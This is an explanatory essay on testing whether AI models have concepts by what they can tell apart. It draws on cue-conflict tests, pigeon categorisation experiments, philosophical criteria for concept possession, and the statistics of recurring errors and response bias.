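# Testing whether an AI model has a concept by what it can and cannot tell apart

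## What the tests ask and how they work

In a discrimination test for a concept, a researcher presents a system with things that fall under the concept and things that do not, and records whether the system tells them apart. Psychologists have long run such tests on animals and young children, who cannot define a concept in words. Computer scientists now run them on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from data instead of following written rules. The researcher wants to establish concept possession, which means that the system has the concept and does not only give answers that happen to agree with it. A program that labels every photograph of a zebra correctly may have the concept of a zebra, or it may only be detecting stripes.

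One correct label isn't enough to show whether a model has a concept, so researchers vary the test items. They vary both the exemplars, which are particular instances of the concept (such as one photograph of a zebra), and the contrast categories, which the model must tell apart from the concept (such as horses). Then they look at which items the model gets wrong, and give more weight to recurring errors.

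### What a concept does

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what concepts are. Some take them to be mental representations, and others take them to be abilities. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, instead describes what concepts do, which is enough for understanding the tests. People use concepts to sort things. For example, *metro* applies to the Munich and London systems but not to a bicycle. People also use concepts to perform other tasks. On Freiesleben's account, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before. Her grasp may be partial, so that she adds positive numbers correctly but makes mistakes when one is negative. Concepts also let people draw inferences. Someone who recognises a zebra can infer a good deal about its insides and its parents that no photograph shows.

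Most of the tests measure how well a model sorts examples, which is easy to score. Philosophers disagree about whether sorting well could ever be enough to count as having the concept.

A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, and two concepts can share an extension without sharing a meaning. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gave the pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Every creature with one organ may also have the other, but the phrases mean different things. Such coincidences happen far more easily in a collection of pictures. If every zebra in the collection has stripes and nothing else does, "zebra" and "striped thing" pick out the same pictures, and a system that learned either concept would give the same answer on every picture. More pictures from the same collection would not show which one it learned, so the researcher has to find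 or make items to which only one of the two concepts applies.

A few such items exist in nature. *Rare polka-dotted zebra foal photographed in Kenya* (Stacey, 2019) describes a week-old plains zebra with white spots on a dark coat instead of stripes, probably because of a rare mutation. The photographer at first took it for another species. Conversely, the okapi has zebra-like stripes on its legs, but its closest living relative is the giraffe. Stripes are therefore a spurious feature, because they go with being a zebra in nearly all the data but do not make an animal a zebra. Freiesleben uses the term more narrowly, for accidents of a particular dataset such as the background, and would probably class stripes as a likely cue that people use too. For testing, both kinds of feature count as spurious, since a system that lacks the concept can use either to answer correctly.

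An internal response to zebras is also not enough for a system to have the concept of a zebra. A network may contain a quantity that rises whenever there is a zebra in the picture, but it would rise just as reliably if it tracked stripes, or the dry grass on which people tend to photograph zebras. Having a concept involves being able to use it, and a response that accompanies zebras doesn't guarantee that ability.

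### Performance, competence and the kinds of model

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the ability the tester wants to measure. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that counts unless something undercuts it. A system can succeed just because the test items were in its training data or because some shallow regularity happens to go with the right answers. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, such as a picture that is too small or an odd word in the question. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend new test items and controlled conditions, as in experiments on people.

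What a tester can observe depends on the kind of model.

An image classifier, a common kind of vision model, takes the colour values of an image's pixels and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. It spreads its scores over those labels even when none of them fits the image.

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, it adds a likely token, takes the longer text as its new input, and repeats. Chatbots are language models trained further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of answers.

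A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. A researcher can give the model a photograph, ask whether there is a zebra in it, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No".

### A test for the concept of a zebra

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vision-language model has the concept of a zebra. A graded discrimination test uses exemplars that range from typical to atypical and contrast categories that range from distant to close. The table lists ten items for the question "Does this picture show a zebra?", with the answers a pure stripe detector would give.

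| Item | Correct answer | Stripe detector |
|---|---|---|
| Adult zebra, standard side view | Yes | Yes |
| Striped foal | Yes | Yes |
| Adult half behind a bush | Yes | Yes, if enough stripes show |
| Outline drawing without stripes | Yes | No |
| Foal with spots | Yes | No |
| Teapot | No | No |
| Cow | No | No |
| Horse | No | No |
| Okapi | No | Probably yes |
| Striped sofa | No | Yes |

A stripe detector would get a perfect score if the researcher left out the outline drawing, the spotted foal, the okapi and the sofa. Horses are close relatives of zebras and look much like them, yet a stripe detector can tell them from zebras as easily as it can teapots. Which feature suffices depends on the alternatives. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples: texture is the most useful feature for telling a zebra from a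 horse, and shape for telling a zebra from a car with zebra stripes. Testing a model on animals increasingly similar to zebras therefore proves little unless some of them share the feature that the researcher suspects the model of using.

Relying on stripes to recognize a zebra doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. Ge and colleagues found that people also rely mainly on texture to distinguish zebras from other four-legged animals. The difference is that when people see a striped sofa, they identify it by its shape rather than its stripes.

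The striped sofa is a cue-conflict item, a test item on which the concept and a spurious feature call for different answers. The term comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018), which tested models on a photograph of a cat altered to have the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50, an image classifier that newer models have since replaced, gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9 per cent and divided nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a set of small images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. It reports that standard vision encoders (networks that turn an image into numbers for further processing) still relied mostly on texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language relied more on shape.

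Clean cue-conflict items are hard to make. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) contains examples in which the borrowed texture includes part of the outline of its source object, so a sofa with stripes copied from a zebra photograph might also have a trace of the zebra's shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises the whole design for reducing the question to shape versus texture and ignoring other cues, such as colour.

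Sometimes a researcher can narrow the difference further with a minimal pair, two items that differ only in the feature that decides whether the concept applies. For zebras, the best approximation might be two pictures with the same meadow, pose and stripes, one of a zebra and one of a painted horse. Language allows cleaner pairs. Millière and Buckner describe a grammar test in which a language model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and the researcher compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The two verbs differ only in number. The phrase includes "cabinet" because a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is".

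### Slips and recurring errors

Suppose the model answers "no" to the zebra behind the bush, but answers correctly when the researcher repeats the question, rewords it, or tries a dozen other half-hidden zebras. The first answer was an occasional error. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the striped sofa under every wording, and does the same with a striped armchair and a car in zebra print. This is a persistent error, one that recurs across repetitions, wordings and examples of the same kind. It is stronger evidence of a missing concept, because a system that had the concept would have little reason to go wrong in the same way each time (how much stronger can be calculated).

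The usefulness of the three kinds of variation depends on the model. An image classifier normally returns the same scores for the same picture, so the researcher needs new pictures rather than repeats. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so even repeating the same prompt can reveal a mistake.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether five vision-language models could count the legs in pictures of birds and mammals after one leg had been added to each animal. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, all since replaced, were asked in two wordings. On average, the five gave the right number 2.12 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. The kind of animal probably acted as a spurious feature: birds have two legs in practically every photograph, and the models answered from that. It is harder to tell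 which ability was missing. A model could fail this test because it lacks a usable concept of a leg, because it cannot count things in a picture, or because it never started counting.

A single overall score can hide the difference between slips and recurring errors. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) gave ten small vision-language models a graded test covering 1,222 categories, with five photographs for each. The models answered four yes-or-no questions about every photograph. For a picture of an aardvark, they had to say whether it contained an aardvark and whether it contained each of three absent things: stained glass (chosen at random), a panda (from the same broad class) and a cougar (an animal that people judge to look similar). A model passed a category only if it answered correctly for all five photographs. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B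 from 2025, passed 97.5 per cent of categories with random contrasts, 92.1 per cent with contrasts from the same class and 77.5 per cent with similar-looking ones.

They also computed joint accuracy, the share of concepts for which a model answers all 20 questions in the set correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 66.2 per cent, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B 65.2. A model that got single questions right 98 times in 100, with its errors scattered at random, would score about the same, so these scores alone don't show that the better model lacked a third of the concepts. But the models' errors were concentrated in similar-looking categories, as one would expect if their grasp of many categories was too coarse to tell similar ones apart.

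LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, recognised the object that was there in all five pictures for 97.5 per cent of categories, the third-best result of the ten models. With similar-looking contrasts, it scored 26.6 per cent. A model strongly biased towards answering "yes" would produce similar figures, and a tester who asked only about objects that were in the picture would have wrongly rated LLaVA-1.5-7B among the best.

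### Names for what is inside a network

The answer also matters to researchers who study the inside of networks, because they name what they find there after human concepts. They look for a unit or pattern of activity that responds to pictures of dog snouts, for example, and label it "dog snout". *What is Missing?* (2026) explicitly states the usual assumption that a concept is a set of input patterns, normally related in meaning, such as images of dog snouts. This defines a concept only by the part of its extension that is in the researcher's collection, so the label is open to Quine's difficulty about hearts and kidneys.

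A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a category off a network's internal activity, can also pick up the wrong category. In Freiesleben's example, a researcher looks for the concept of a basketball using pictures in which basketballs are the only orange things, and may find the concept of orange instead. Millière and Buckner point out that even a probe that picks up the right category shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

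Some tools that explain a classifier's decisions assume that single units stand for human concepts, and Freiesleben warns that faulty assumptions here will give faulty explanations. If the unit labelled "zebra" actually tracks stripes, the explanation will look right on every ordinary photograph of a zebra, and the user will have no warning that the classifier may treat a striped sofa as a zebra.

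## Discrimination experiments with animals

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, had to infer from an animal's choices which feature of the pictures it was using, and their first inference was sometimes wrong. Computer scientists faced the same problem decades later, when they had to work out whether a model was recognizing zebras or only their stripes.

### Pigeons and photographs of people

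In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed hungry pigeons colour slides on a small screen behind a transparent key that registered their pecks. A session had about 80 slides, and roughly half of them showed at least one person. The people varied in number, age, clothing and posture, and some were far away or partly hidden. Pecking could earn the bird grain only when the slide showed a person.

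Delius, Emmerton and colleagues report in *Picture-object recognition in pigeons* that, after about 700 trials, Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons pecked more often at slides with people than at slides without. When shown 80 new slides, the birds immediately preferred the ones with people. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) noted that other laboratories had repeated the result.

The new slides controlled for rote memory. Pigeons remember pictures very well, so a bird could have memorised the first slides one by one, but that would have helped much less with slides it had not seen. Herrnstein and Loveland also checked whether the colours in a slide indicated that it contained a person, and found no such clue.

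Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when its situation demands one. Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022) chose this sentence as the motto of their review, *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*. The pigeons learned so easily that Herrnstein and Loveland suspected they had the concept of people before the experiment began. Dittrich and Adam (2010) doubt this, because it assumes that pigeons see photographs much as people do.

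### Which features the birds used

Testing animals on new photographs of the same kind does not rule out that they rely on a spurious feature. Greene (1983) found that pigeons that had learned such a task relied mostly on the background. To make what are now called cue-conflict items, she added the person the birds had learned to peck at to scenes that had never earned them food, and removed the person from scenes that had. The pigeons still responded to most of the scenes as they had before the change.

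Edwards and Honig (1987) used each scene twice, once with a person in it and once without, so the background no longer predicted whether a person was present. The two pictures of each scene formed a minimal pair, or nearly one. According to Delius and colleagues, the pigeons now learned to use the person as the cue.

How quickly the pigeons learned depended on which pictures they were rewarded for pecking. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, report that the birds learned fast when Edwards and Honig rewarded pecks at the pictures with people. When the experimenters rewarded pecks at the empty scenes instead, the birds learned as slowly as if the pictures had been divided at random. A psychologist who tried only the second arrangement might have concluded that pigeons cannot group pictures of people.

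A pigeon that responds to a person may be responding to only a few parts of the person. In the experiments that Soto and Wasserman review, many features jointly controlled the birds' choices. Pigeons that had learned to peck at people also pecked at dolls, primates and other animals, and how much they did so depended on how many features these shared with people. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) suggest that pigeons use a few visual features to tell birds from mammals.

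The variety of the training pictures also affected how well pigeons sorted new ones. In *Concept Learning in Animals*, Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) describe an experiment in which pigeons sorted pictures of cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking one of four keys. Birds trained on one example of each category reached the required accuracy in 6 days, while those trained on 12 examples took 22. But on new pictures, the birds trained on 12 examples scored 62 per cent and those trained on one scored 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Zentall and colleagues suggest that with more examples in memory, a new picture is more likely to resemble one of them. If so, even good performance on new pictures could come from their resemblance to remembered ones.

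In another experiment, the researchers split the cat pictures arbitrarily between two keys and the pictures of a second category, such as flowers, between two others. When a bird chose the wrong key, it chose the other key for the same category 56 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. These errors suggest that the birds saw the members of a category as alike, even though the task gave them no reason to.

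On a stricter reading by Delius and colleagues, Herrnstein's pigeons learned that pecking at some pictures brought food and pecking at others did not, and nobody determined which features of the pictures the birds used. Photographs are designed for human eyes, and the ancestors of birds and mammals diverged some 310 million years ago, so a photograph of a person may not look like a person to a pigeon. A pigeon that fails to recognise people on slides might therefore still recognise them in the park.

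### Perceptual, associative and relational concepts

Zentall and colleagues divide the concepts psychologists have studied in animals into several kinds. A perceptual concept, such as "cat", groups things that look alike in some respects, even if no single feature is common to them all. The 1964 experiment tested for one of these.

An associative concept groups things that share an association but need not look alike, such as a chair, the spoken word "chair" and the written word. In an experiment by Urcuioli and colleagues (1989), pigeons learned to choose a circle after seeing either red or vertical lines, and a dot after seeing either green or horizontal lines. They then learned to choose blue after red, and white after green. When the experimenters showed the lines again and offered blue and white, most of the birds tended to choose blue after vertical lines and white after horizontal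 ones, although they had never learned those pairings.

A relational concept, such as "same" or "larger than", applies to a relation between things. A single picture can't be an instance of it, so the animal has to compare at least two.

Authors use these terms differently. Pusch and colleagues call perceptual groupings "categories" and reserve "concept" for groupings whose members need not look alike, so by their definition the pigeons of 1964 learned a category. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues apply the threefold division to artificial neural networks in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (2021). They treat an image classifier's labelling of new photographs as perceptual concept learning, and judge that relational concepts were harder for the networks of that time.

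### Matching colours

Relational concepts have proved difficult to test for in practice, although they should be easier to test for than perceptual ones because the experimenter can replace every item and keep only the relation.

The usual test for "same" is a matching task. A pigeon sees a sample, such as a red light, and then has to peck whichever of two other lights has the same colour. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, explain that there are three ways to get this right:

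- The bird can memorise whole displays, so that red in the middle with red on the left and green on the right means "peck left".
- It can learn a separate rule for each sample, such as "after red, peck red".
- It can learn to peck whatever matches the sample.

Only a bird that has learned to peck whatever matches should cope at once with items unlike any in its training.

In one early experiment, pigeons trained with red and green to peck the colour they had just seen did reasonably well when the experimenters switched to yellow and blue. The birds could have done this without a concept of sameness, because pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green. A bird that had learned only "after red, peck red" would also peck yellow after yellow. This is stimulus generalisation, in which an animal extends a learned response to things that resemble what it learned on.

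A follow-up used a circle and a cross for training and red and green for the test, so the test stimuli no longer resembled the training stimuli. The birds again did well. But pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly even without earlier training, so their speed was weak evidence that they had a concept of matching.

Wright and colleagues (1988) trained one group of pigeons on 152 cartoon-like images, such as a bee, a camel and a windmill, and another group on only two images. Delius and colleagues report that the first group needed about 6,500 trials to reach 75 per cent correct, and the second about 1,200. With pictures of objects they had never seen, the first group scored 80 per cent and the second 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Both groups had reached the same standard in training, and their scores differed only on the new pictures.

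Failures to transfer were just as hard to interpret. Colombo and Scarf describe an experiment that varied how often pigeons had to peck the sample before the two choices appeared. Pigeons that pecked it once or not at all failed with new items, while those that pecked it 10 or 20 times succeeded. Another laboratory required 20 pecks and its pigeons still failed, because it had trained them with two items instead of three. Two items give only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, while three give twelve. With 20 pecks and three training items, pigeons did as well as monkeys. The set-up of the task had caused the earlier failures of performance, so they did not show a lack of competence.

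A different version of the test showed the birds 16 small icons at once, either all identical or all different. Pigeons learned to peck one key for "same" and another for "different", and they scored between 71 and 79 per cent with icons they had never seen. Zentall and colleagues report that when the experimenters then reduced the number of icons, the birds repeatedly pecked "same" for two different icons and soon stopped responding to such displays.

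The pigeons may have been responding to how much variety a display contained. One measure of variety is entropy, which for *n* different icons in equal numbers is log₂ *n* bits. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1, and any number of identical icons has 0. A pigeon that had learned to peck "different" for 4 bits and "same" for 0 would find two different icons closer to "same". Using new icons did not remove this spurious feature, because the new displays had exactly as much variety as the old ones. In later experiments with only two items at a time, pigeons did learn to tell same from different.

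### Animals that detect their own errors

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, doubted that sorting pictures could be enough to show that an animal has a concept, even with good controls. They discussed the 1976 experiments of Herrnstein and colleagues, in which pigeons sorted pictures by whether they showed trees, water or a particular person. The pigeons could tell even partly visible or distant trees from near misses such as celery and a vine climbing a wall.

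Allen and Hauser's counterexample is a person who learns to pick out distributors from other parts of a car engine by their shape. He can do this without knowing that a distributor routes current to the spark plugs, and we would not then say that he has the concept of a distributor. He can recognise distributors without recognising them *as* distributors. Someone who knows what the part does could also identify one with an unfamiliar shape and reject an object that only looks like one.

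Allen and Hauser also find a gap in ants between recognising something and having a concept of it. Workers of the species *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which they identify by chemicals such as oleic acid. They will also carry out a live nestmate that a researcher has daubed with oleic acid. In the ants' normal surroundings, the things that smell of oleic acid are exactly the dead ants, so the ants recognise dead nestmates reliably, but Allen and Hauser see no reason to credit them with a concept of death.

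An animal that mistakes a living companion for a dead one may still have a concept of death, since a doctor can make the same mistake when a drug makes a living person look dead. Allen and Hauser give more weight to how the animal behaves after such a mistake. People who have been fooled once become more careful about what they accept as evidence of death, which suggests that they represent death separately from its signs. To test this in other species, Allen and Hauser proposed drugging an animal so that it appeared dead to its companions, letting it revive, and later repeating the procedure with the same animal and then with a different one. If the companions changed their response both times, that would be strong evidence that they have a concept of death. Allen and Hauser offered this as a thought experiment and acknowledged the ethical difficulties.

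Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, turned the idea into a general proposal. It is reasonable, he argued, to attribute a concept of X to an organism that:

1. systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own errors in discriminating them; and
3. can learn to discriminate better as a consequence of detecting those errors.

Allen's argument rests mainly on the second condition, that the animal can detect its own errors. If a monkey mistakes a vine for a snake, its response fits what it perceives at that moment, so it cannot detect the error from that perception alone. It must compare its response with something else. Allen concludes that the animal needs an internal standard that represents the world independently of its current perception, and he thinks such a representation deserves to be called a concept.

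The third condition partly answers the objection that the monkey could correct its first look at the vine by looking again, without using a concept. A second look explains why the monkey calms down, but not why it does better with the next vine.

Ordinary pigeon experiments do not meet these conditions, even though the birds improve. The experimenter detects the errors and marks them by withholding food. Pusch and colleagues describe a model of category learning in which the bird learns in proportion to the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. The bird can register that it got less grain than it expected without representing the picture as one that had no person in it.

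Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, thinks that vervet monkeys meet the conditions. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong call, or call when there is no predator, but they improve with age. This improvement suggests, but does not show, that they notice their own mistakes, since they could have learned from how the adults reacted. Allen stressed that researchers had not investigated the second and third conditions thoroughly.

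### Davidson's objection and Parellada's

The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that any animal without language has concepts. He agreed that telling cats from other things is not enough for having the concept of a cat. On his view, to believe that a cat has climbed a tree, a creature must know roughly what cats and trees are, and that takes many other beliefs. It must also understand that its belief could be false. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and am surprised to find none, I recognise that my belief did not match the facts. Davidson held that recognising this requires the concepts of belief and objective truth, and that only creatures with language have them.

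Davidson and Allen both connect concepts with error, but they disagree about how much a creature must understand to notice an error. Davidson thinks it needs the idea of being wrong, while Allen thinks it only needs to register a mismatch and adjust. One problem with Davidson's requirement, which Parellada mentions, is that it might imply that people with impaired language lack beliefs.

Parellada argues that experiments cannot decide between the two views. Allen called his proposal empirical and compared his conditions to blood on a suspect's socks, which is good evidence of murder but not part of what murder is. Parellada replies that we know what murder is before we look at the socks, whereas the question about animals is partly what it means to have a concept. Experiments can test whether an animal meets each of the three conditions. But it is a conceptual claim that an animal which meets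 them may be credited with a concept, and no observation of monkeys could refute someone who defines concepts as Davidson does. Observations can still make one definition more useful than another, and Parellada thinks the observations of vervets support Allen's.

### Error detection in a model with fixed weights

Allen wrote his conditions for organisms, which keep learning throughout their lives, but a neural network usually learns during a separate training phase. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Stabinger and colleagues explain that during training, a formula called the loss function measures the difference between the network's output and the correct output given in the training data, and the training procedure then changes the weights to reduce that difference. Like the pigeon that gets no grain, the network improves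 because of its errors without having to detect any of them.

An ordinary image classifier cannot meet Allen's third condition once training ends and its weights are fixed, because its answer to one picture has no effect on its answer to the next. A language model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it could label one of them wrong and then classify later items in the same conversation better without any change to its weights. The improvement would last only while the earlier text remained in the input, and Allen's wording does not settle whether that would count as learning.

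Fixed weights are less of an obstacle to the second condition. They hold whatever the network retained from training, regardless of its current input, so they could in principle contain the kind of internal standard that Allen describes. A researcher can look for signs of such a standard by having a model judge examples it produced. The researcher would have to keep the correct answer out of the conversation to avoid detecting the error for the model. They would also need to ask about the model's correct answers, because a model that withdrew every answer when questioned would appear to catch all its mistakes.

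## When a recurring error shows that a concept is missing

Allen's criterion requires that a model be able to detect its own errors. Testers rarely know whether it can, but they can always look at how its errors are distributed. To infer a missing concept from recurring errors, a tester has to show that the errors are too regular to be slips and that a missing concept explains them better than anything else does. The first can mostly be shown with arithmetic. The second is harder to show, partly because philosophers disagree about how wrong someone can be about a concept and still have it.

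### How often slips recur by chance

Suppose a model has the concept of a zebra but slips on 5 per cent of questions, at random. If a tester shows it five half-hidden zebras, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, so a single error means little. The chance of four or more mistakes is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 33,000. Testers who examine many concepts have more chances of seeing a freak run, but not enough to matter here. With five questions on each of 1,222 categories, the number that Padmanabhan and colleagues used, slips at this rate would produce such a run somewhere in only about 4 per cent of tests.

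If a model without the concept gets 80 per cent of half-hidden zebras wrong, it is 16 times as likely as a model with the concept to get any one of them wrong, and about 25,000 times as likely to get at least four in five wrong. By Bayes' rule, the tester should multiply the odds that the concept is missing by 16 after one error, or by 25,000 after at least four errors in five. A tester who began by thinking the model was 100 times likelier to have the concept than to lack it would still think it probably had the concept after one error. After at least four errors in five, the same tester should think it about 250 times likelier that the concept was missing. The 80 per cent figure is invented, but with 50 per cent, a model without the concept would still be about 6,000 times as likely to make that many errors.

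These ratios compare a missing concept only with random slips as an explanation for the errors. Wrong labels or a confusing question can also make errors recur, so the repeated errors are not evidence for a missing concept over either of those causes.

### Mean and joint accuracy

Joint accuracy, the share of concepts for which a model answers every question correctly, depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose a test has 20 questions per concept and a model answers 95 per cent of all questions correctly. If its errors are independent, its joint accuracy is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If its errors fall on as few concepts as possible, it gets every question wrong for 5 per cent of concepts and every question right for the rest, so its joint accuracy is 95 per cent. If it makes exactly one error on every concept, its joint accuracy is zero.

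Comparing mean accuracy with joint accuracy shows whether errors cluster. For a given mean, *higher* joint accuracy is the sign of missing concepts, because it means that a few concepts account for most of the errors.

Real models will usually fall between these extremes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It also describes a suitable statistical model for questions that come in groups. Each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution, and the number of correct answers in the group then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The table applies this model to concepts, with 20 questions per concept and a mean accuracy of 95 per cent. The correlation ρ measures how strongly a correct answer to one question about a concept predicts a correct answer to another question about the same concept.

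| Correlation ρ | Joint accuracy | Independent questions that the 20 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 |

The last column uses the design effect, a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers. For a group of *n* answers with correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), and dividing *n* by it gives the equivalent number of independent answers. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions about zebras measure the model's overall accuracy about as precisely as two questions about unrelated concepts.

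The results of Padmanabhan and colleagues allow a partial check of this kind. Their best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passed 93.3 per cent of categories on questions about the object that was present, and 97.5, 92.1 and 77.5 per cent on the three kinds of contrast. If failures on the four kinds of question were independent, its joint accuracy, the share of categories it passed on all four, would be the product of these scores, 64.9 per cent. The actual figure was 66.2 per cent. If the model had simply lacked a fixed set of categories, it would have failed the same ones on every kind of question, and its joint accuracy would have been close to its lowest score, 77.5 per cent. So its failures look more like confusions with particular look-alikes than like missing categories.

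Those confusions may or may not have recurred from one photograph to the next. The model passed 77.5 per cent of the sets of five questions. If it got 95 per cent of single questions right and its errors were scattered at random, it would pass almost exactly that share (0.95⁵ is 77.4 per cent). If it got clearly fewer single questions right, its errors were clustered in the same sets.

### Repeated answers to one question

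All these calculations go wrong if the tester counts answers as independent when they are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on each question has two parts: the model's average score on that question, and a random part that differs from one answer to the next. If a tester asks *n* questions and collects *K* answers to each, the variance of the overall score is

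(variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*.

Repeating each question reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the model's randomness. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from zero to one, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. A hundred answers about one photograph of a zebra behind a bush show a good deal about how the model handles that photograph, but very little about how it handles other half-hidden zebras.

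A tester who counts the hundred answers as a hundred independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single ones. Using Anthropic models of the time, Miller compared standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of a score, with and without allowing for such groups. Allowing for them made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in several languages. Translating a problem rewords it thoroughly and still did not produce independent evidence, so a tester should not expect ordinary rewording to do so.

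New examples are better, but they can also share an unnoticed cause of error. If the five half-hidden zebras all come from one dim film, and the dimness makes a model fail on all five or on none, the chance of four or more errors is 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 33,000.

A chatbot's error can also recur because of its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers, since this can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. A model that gives the wrong answer 55 per cent of the time at the normal setting would give it every time at zero, so the tester would record a persistent error where the model was choosing almost at random.

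### A bias towards "yes" or "no"

A model can also make the same mistake again and again because it prefers one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates such a bias from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart. It starts from two numbers. The hit rate *H* is the share of zebras to which the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of other things to which it answers "yes". Sensitivity is then

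d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The formula assumes that the model's evidence for "zebra" varies in the same bell-shaped way for zebras and for other things. The accuracies below are for a test that is half zebras.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
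| Leans towards "yes" | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | 72.5% |
| Leans towards "no" | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 72.5% |
| No bias | 79.5% | 20.5% | 1.6 | 79.5% |
| Says "yes" to nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | 50% |

The top three models are equally good at telling zebras from other things, though one wrongly accepts half the contrast items and another misses half the zebras. A tester who looked only at the zebras would rank the last model equal to the first.

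Padmanabhan and colleagues found that some models seem to lean towards saying an object is present and others towards saying it is absent. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised nearly every object that was present but also accepted many that were not. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later model, recognised the object in all five photographs for only 35.8 per cent of categories, but correctly rejected a random contrast in all five for 90 per cent. Their joint accuracies were similarly poor, at 15.0 and 17.4 per cent. These scores count categories rather than single answers, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for d′.

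A bias can easily be mistaken for a missing concept. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested models on the words "all" and "some". In one text version, the model reads that there are 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them are red. Many of the ten models scored at or below chance when asked whether all the blocks were red, although they correctly denied that all the blocks were blue. The researchers suspect a bias towards answering "no" rather than a missing concept of "all".

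An even simpler habit could also explain the error: answering "no" to every question containing "all" and "yes" to every question containing "some". Four of the test's six kinds of item ask about "all", and the right answer to three of those is "no". The other two ask about "some", and the right answer to both is "yes". A model with this habit would therefore be right on five of the six kinds and fail only the kind that many of the models failed. Only Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from 2025, were nearly perfect on all six.

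A tester who can read a model's probabilities has a more direct check. Padmanabhan and colleagues added up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes" and divided by the total for "yes" and "no". Suppose this figure is 0.4 whenever all the blocks are red and 0.05 whenever at least one is not. The model then answers "no" every time, but its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly, so lowering the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.2 would correct all its errors.

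### What a stripe detector would score

High sensitivity does not show that a model is detecting the right thing. Suppose that stripes agree with the label "zebra" on 95 per cent of the images in a collection. On the other 5 per cent, either a zebra has no visible stripes or something else has them. A pure stripe detector is right whenever stripes and label agree and wrong whenever they conflict, so if a share *q* of the test items are cue-conflict items, it scores 1 − *q*:

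| Test | Share of cue-conflict items | Stripe detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the collection | 5% | 95% |
| Half ordinary, half cue-conflict | 50% | 50% |
| Cue-conflict items only | 100% | 0% |

A small random sample may contain no conflict items, in which case the stripe detector would get a perfect score. For 20 images, the chance of this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, as before.

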